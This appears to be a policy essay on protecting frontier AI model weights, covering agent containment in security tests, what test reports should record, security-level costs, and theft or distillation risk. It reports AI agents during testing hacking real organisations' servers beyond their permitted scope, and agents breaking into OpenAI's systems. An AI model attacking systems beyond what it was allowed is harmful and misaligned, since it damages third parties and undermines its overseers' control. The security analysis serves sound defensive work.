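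Anthropic's incidents did not require a zero-day. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the tests, left the environment connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models that they had no internet access. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office summarises this account and adds that the models ran without the safeguards used in the public versions. The models got in with simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). A model told that every machine it can reach is part of an exercise can mistake real companies' servers for legitimate targets.

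The letter also mentions AISI's August 4 disclosure that agents running on Mythos 5 had carried out hacking activity against real targets. Common Dreams reports that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking, told Reuters he believed other companies had kept similar incidents quiet. That is one expert's opinion, but Anthropic found its own cases only when it looked for them.

Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken the law and must keep its records of the incidents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A senator asked both companies for more information about their security practices. Neither step gives testers rules for containing an agent. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security company NyxLab, on what such rules would have to cover, including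 what authority agents have and which of their actions need approval.

The ARTEMIS study recorded no activity outside its permitted scope. Its rules listed the parts of the network that testers could touch and banned actions that might damage data or interrupt services. A trained monitor watched each session, and the university's IT staff watched the network. The team could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection.

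The July incidents suggest some additions to tests in closed environments. Testers should try to reach the internet from inside the environment before any agent starts, and a firewall should enforce the limits in the instructions. The developer and any outside supplier should agree in writing who is responsible for isolating the environment.

These precautions make tests less realistic. If the security team knows that a test is under way and approves each alarm, nobody learns whether it would have caught the intruder. A company can reduce this problem by telling only a few managers, who can stop the test, while the rest of the security team works as usual. Getting permission to test other organizations' systems is harder. The ARTEMIS rules put outside suppliers and cloud providers off limits, as a university must when it doesn't own those systems, but Cathedral got into Anthropic through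 that kind of supplier. Developers would need contracts that let them test the services they rely on, or at least copies of those services.

### What a test report should state

Security test results depend so heavily on the tools used that a report that doesn't name them is hard to use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked successive models to find the same 21 known bugs by reading source code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the newer models recognised older bugs from their training data, but on the nine bugs that no model recognised, the counts still rose from zero to one to five. Method mattered as much, as Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs by reviewing code and none with either of two other techniques.

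The agent software around a model also affects its performance. On the live network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, although the two agents had done about equally well on a standard set of hacking puzzles. A developer that chose its testing tool by puzzle scores would have had no reason to prefer ARTEMIS.

A report that an auditor or a customer could compare with a security tier should include at least these items:

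| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Attacker | RAND class imitated, and the access the testers started with |
| Tools | Each model and version, the agent software, and the date |
| Safeguards | Whether the models could refuse, and whether the testers had vetted access |
| Budget | Staff hours, computing cost, and the number of separate attempts |
| Defenders | Whether they knew about the test and could block the testers |
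| Limits | Systems, suppliers and methods that were off limits |
| Result | Valid findings, false alarms, and how close the testers got to the weights |

The number of attempts is the easiest item to improve. Fourteen 16-hour runs of the cheaper ARTEMIS version would cost about $4,100. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so the runs would not be fully independent, and testers should vary the models and starting points. People would still have to test for bribery and break-ins.

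How long a test result stays current depends on when the test was run and which model the testers used. If they used the best closed model without safeguards, comparable open-weight models may appear as little as four months later, so the developer should repeat the test within that time. If they used the best open-weight model, the result is out of date once someone publishes a clearly better one. The developer should also repeat the test after a major change to its network, however recent the last test was.

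Flaws that a developer's own agents find in a test are urgent, because the developer should assume that attackers will soon find them too. Anthropic is cutting the time it gives software vendors to fix serious flaws from 90 days to 30 for reports made from January 2027, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

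More frequent testing also means more findings for people to check, and five of the 11 findings from the cheaper ARTEMIS version were wrong. Newer models seem to do better. *Project Glasswing*, daily.dev's summary of an Anthropic post, reports that independent reviewers confirmed 90.6 percent of the findings they checked in a large bug-hunting project using Mythos Preview. That project searched source code, where findings are easier to verify than on a live network. Even there, the main bottleneck was sorting through bugs rather than finding them, so a developer that tests every four months has to budget for staff to confirm and fix what the agents find.

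## What are the costs of raising requirements too late or too early?

Security tests and capability measurements can show that a developer's protections are falling behind, but someone still has to decide when to pay for better ones. If a requirement comes too late, a thief may steal the model weights before the new protections are in place. If it comes too early, the developer spends money and slows its research to stop attackers who can't yet threaten it. Acting too early is easier to correct, because a developer can relax an unnecessary rule but can't recover stolen weights.

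### The case for acting early

The argument for acting early has three premises:

1. Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights.
2. Strong protections take years to build.
3. Attackers start using new AI tools as soon as they appear.

If all three hold, a developer that waits for proof that attackers can defeat its defences will probably have its model weights stolen before it can strengthen those defences.

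The theft of a model cannot be undone, but a requirement raised after the theft still protects every model the developer trains later. The lasting harm depends on what the thief can do before comparable models appear elsewhere, and on whether the thief has the chips to run the copy. Being unable to undo a theft therefore matters most for models with rare and dangerous abilities.

Long lead times justify starting the slow work early, but they don't justify adopting all of SL4 at once, because some measures are much quicker than others. Shielded buildings and new chips take years, but developers have already adopted some SL4 measures without rebuilding their data centres. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a rule that only approved programs may run, which is an SL4 measure. It also lists limits on outgoing data, though the network enforces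 these limits and SL4 calls for hardware enforcement.

Suppose a protection costs $200 million, of which $50 million is for slow work, and there is a 50% chance that the developer will need it. Building everything now costs $200 million, while doing the slow work now and the rest only if necessary costs $125 million on average.

There is good evidence that ordinary criminals adopt AI quickly. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his working files and reported the attacks less than seven months after the older of the two models came out. He often gave only vague instructions and left the AI to find the weaknesses and write the attack code. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and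 Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

None of this shows that criminals can steal a frontier model. AI developers and their partners also get the strongest models first. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI run restricted programmes that give defenders early access so they can fix flaws before attackers routinely find them. The third premise is therefore only partly true, and how far it holds depends on whether defenders use their head start.

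Even if all three premises held, the timing would depend on costs. Acting early is worthwhile if

*p × H > C*

where *p* is how much the early protection lowers the chance of theft, *H* is the harm a theft would do, and *C* is the extra cost of having the protection early. Suppose *C* is $200 million, *p* is 5 percentage points and *H* is $10 billion. The expected saving is $500 million, so the public gains from acting early. If the company would bear only $1 billion of the harm, its own expected saving is $50 million, and it would do better to wait. These figures are invented, but they show how a regulator and a company could agree on every fact and still disagree about timing.

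### How secure are developers today?

The cost of raising a requirement also depends on how far developers are from meeting it. Public estimates of their security are few and informal. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, estimated in the talk *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said nobody had stated these levels publicly. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at broadly SL3.

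The two estimates are compatible, since developers could have moved up a level in a year. But neither comes from an audit, and the later one is hard to reconcile with the incidents described in the same essay. In March 2026, Anthropic misconfigured its content management system and prematurely revealed information about Mythos Preview. Later that month, it accidentally published the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The essay cites these lapses as evidence of low baseline security, yet SL3 requires every SL2 control, including monitoring for configuration errors and reviewing suppliers' security.

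The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into OpenAI's own systems and got hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen, and that there are probably many similar undisclosed cases.

None of these incidents is known to have involved the theft of weights, and a company can protect its weights much better than its website or research notes. A single level for a whole company can therefore overstate or understate how well its weights are protected. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, is more pessimistic, though the speaker thought the problem could be solved. The evidence suggests that the leading developers have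 many SL3 controls, but not that their weights are safe from a capable criminal syndicate.

### What stronger protections cost

If developers are near SL3, the next step is SL4, where RAND expects much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience. A developer has to remove software and connections until its staff can check and monitor everything security-critical that remains, often by hand. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether the most disruptive measures were worth the trouble:

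| Measure | View in favour | View against |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the number of people who can access the weights, for example to the low tens | Weights can't be secure without it | Unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified |
| Limiting how much data can leave systems that hold the weights | Very useful, with little effect on legitimate work | Ineffective, and severely harmful to legitimate work |

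The experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones matter most. That makes it hard to save money by choosing a few SL4 measures and skipping the rest. But they overwhelmingly agreed on two priorities: modern, well-run security infrastructure and confidential computing, which keeps data protected while a processor uses it. In 2024 they thought confidential computing was feasible in the near term but not ready for everyday use. A developer unsure about the rest of SL4 would take less risk by starting with these two priorities.

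Protecting against the strongest states is even more burdensome. Thiergart said that separating information as strictly as US intelligence programmes do would make AI companies too unproductive to compete. She also considered government security clearances too slow for the industry, and doubted that leading engineers would move to remote data centres. She said it was an open question whether a company could keep running its models at SL5 at all. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, RAND's study of algorithmic insights also found that some protections restrict remote work, travel and communication.

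Cutting a frontier model off from the internet might sacrifice less revenue once AI can automate research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model's economic value to come increasingly from research inside the company, rather than from customers. Cutting it off could still slow that research.

Developers also worry about losing ground to less careful rivals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research but stresses that the whole field has to adopt it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

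This worry has to be weighed against the chance that a rival steals the lead instead. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites estimates from around early 2025 that Chinese AI was 7 to 10 months behind American AI. Suppose a US developer is seven months ahead, stronger security slows its research by 15 percent, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. The developer would lose 1.8 months of progress in a year. To make up for that loss, the security would have to reduce that year's chance of theft by about 26 percentage points (1.8 ÷ 7). If the slowdown were only 5 percent, about 9 points would be enough.

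The size of the slowdown is therefore crucial, but RAND's experts couldn't agree on it. Anthropic's prototype of extreme security practices is useful partly because the company is measuring how they affect productivity. The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else, and including it would favour stronger security.

### Are the basics enough?

One argument for changing the tiers very little is that most attacks succeed because of ordinary mistakes. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave this view some support in June 2026. In the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of the agencies urged leaders to get "the basics right" and listed five actions:

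- reduce the number of exposed systems
- install security updates faster
- deal with old, unsupported systems
- tighten control over who has access
- prepare for incidents before they happen

CyberScoop points out that this advice has hardly changed for decades. It still applies to many attacks strengthened by AI. Criminals using ARTEX mostly exploited weak targets, and the lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026 involved configuration and supplier access rather than unknown software flaws. Even a determined attacker may use an old weakness. RAND notes that the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years.

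A developer below SL3 should therefore finish the basics before buying elaborate protections. An SL4 chip won't help if another copy of the weights is on a poorly protected server.

But the agencies accepted that the basics would not stop every attack. They called defence in depth essential, expected new zero-days, and told leaders to assume that "breaches will occur". When an incident happens, they advised containing the damage and recovering quickly. That works for a company that can restore its files after a ransomware attack, but a developer can't make stolen weights secret again. The agencies were also addressing leaders of organisations in general, few of which hold anything that a foreign intelligence service would spend a year trying to steal.

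Doing the basics first is therefore good advice for almost any developer. But the basics are enough only where the likely attackers will move on to an easier target, so they can't replace SL4 for a model that states specifically want to steal. The agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months, which is a reason to review the attackers in each tier even if the list of basics stays the same.

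### How quickly do stolen weights lose value?

The other argument for leaving the tiers alone is that open-weight models will soon match any model a thief could steal. Estimates of the lag vary with the method. AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking skills, and CyberScoop reports 6 to 8 months for open models in general. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) puts the lag at about six months to a year for the best Chinese models, though newer ones are competitive on some tasks, according to Rescorla. Uren concludes that governments can't keep dangerous models from criminals and should prepare for anyone to be able to run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

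Uren is discussing guardrails and export bans rather than theft, but the same reasoning weakens the case for guarding a model that will soon have free equivalents. Falling training costs weaken that case further. RAND reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needed $200 million of computing would need $25 million two years later, if rivals knew the newer techniques and computing prices stayed the same.

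Rivals can also copy abilities without stealing weights, by training their own models on a leading model's answers. On September 8, 2026, the NSA (2026) and two other US agencies warned that Chinese companies were doing this on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that six companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Better security for the weights would not stop this, although monitoring customers' queries might. The campaigns show that these companies don't want to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

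The short-lived-value argument is much stronger for some models than for others:

| Model | Would a stolen copy lose most of its value within months? |
|---|---|
| Released model with hacking skills close to those of open-weight models | Yes, for a criminal who can download something similar |
| Released model far ahead in hacking | Only once others catch up, and criminals could do great harm first |
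| Model that helps people create novel weapons | Not reliably, because nobody may publish an equivalent |
| Unreleased model that can automate AI research | No, because a rival could use it at once to build a better one |

These answers are inferences from what each kind of thief would want. The last row matters most for SL4 and SL5, and The Cipher Brief argues that unreleased models are the real risk to US interests. A lag measured on released models is weak evidence about unreleased ones. A few months of secrecy also gives defenders time to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

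Google DeepMind has a different reason for thinking that weights alone may be worth less. In the framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it expects AI to accelerate research through systems of models built into researchers' workflows. A thief with only the weights would have to rebuild the rest of the system. This is a fair argument against costly security for models that only speed up research. It is weaker for models that can do the research themselves, and DeepMind recommends exceptional security for those despite the cost.

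Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. A company in that position would gain a lot from stealing a model that it lacked the chips to train. However, it would also have fewer chips to run the model, so it could do less research with it than the original developer.

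Thiergart gives another reason to keep investing in security after rivals catch up. When two countries are level and AI is speeding up research, each gains more from sabotaging the other. An intruder who can reach the weights might be able to damage them, and some defences protect against both theft and sabotage.

### Could defenders gain the advantage?

A developer might also wait in the hope that AI will make strong security cheaper. Rescorla is doubtful, writing that AI is very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, that progress in using it for defence has been limited, and that attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time.

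Some companies already report savings, however. In Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, the co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal describes using AI models to replace part of the work of expensive outside consultants. A co-founder of the assistant startup Town said continuous security monitoring used to cost too much to be worth it but no longer does. Another founder said many of the flaws these tools find are in older systems. If this is generally true, attackers' advantage could shrink as companies fix their old software. These are founders' impressions, not measurements of how many attacks they stopped.

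Researchers are also working on cheaper ways to slow thieves. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs for signs of theft, as a step from SL3 towards SL4. The aim is to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, which would give a security team much longer to notice an intruder if the method works against real attackers.

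Whether waiting makes sense depends on the protection. AI can help a company review code and watch its network, but it can't build a shielded data centre or make a background check on an engineer much more revealing. Work that AI won't speed up has to start early. Software defences shouldn't wait either, because AI has helped attackers most there, but the developer can expect to improve them later with little effort. The best measures to postpone are disruptive ones that a company can switch on quickly, such as a much shorter list of people who can use the weights.

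### When the required level is out of reach

A developer may find that it needs SL4 or SL5 and can't reach it in time. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024. The developer then has four main options, which it can combine:

| Option | What it achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Gives the developer time to finish protections | Less careful rivals may move ahead |
| Expose the model to fewer people | Leaves fewer routes to the weights | Slows the staff who lose access |
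| Seek government help | Adds intelligence and expertise that companies lack | Takes time and depends on politics |
| Accept the gap and disclose it | Lets others prepare and judge the risk | Doesn't protect the weights |

Delaying a release does little to prevent theft, because the trained weights are already on the company's servers. To avoid creating a model it can't protect, a developer has to postpone training, as Anthropic did when it moved pre-training of its next model to January 2027. This works best if the missing protection is nearly finished, because a two-month delay is much easier to sustain against competitors than a three-year one.

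Restricting access is usually faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies start by listing their internal models, including versions without safeguards and models deliberately trained to behave badly. They could then apply stronger protection to the riskiest ones, which would also let them try out SL4 on a small part of their work. The essay advises surveying employees before tightening security and offering support such as flexible working and counselling. A company that ignores its staff's objections may lose the specialists it needs.

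Giving fewer users direct access need not reduce research much if the others can work through narrow interfaces. If the developer can't build these interfaces quickly, it has to decide which experiments to give up.

Government help matters most at SL5, which RAND thinks will probably require assistance from the national security community. The Cipher Brief proposes that US intelligence agencies warn developers when states target them, and that the president designate AI and advanced computing as critical infrastructure, with one agency responsible for helping the industry. Thiergart suggests giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building rules if they reach a stated security level, and having intelligence agencies test their defences. These incentives would reduce the disadvantage of acting first. But a company can't count on them when it plans a training run, and companies outside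 the United States might get no help.

Accepting the gap is the easiest option to misuse, because a company can call it a temporary exception and then do nothing. An honest disclosure would say which of RAND's attacker classes the developer can't stop, without describing the weaknesses. For example, a company could state that its weights are not secure against a standard state operation (OC4). Governments and customers would learn a good deal from this, and skilled attackers could find out most of it by probing anyway. The disclosure should also give a date for closing the gap and say what the developer will do if it misses that date.
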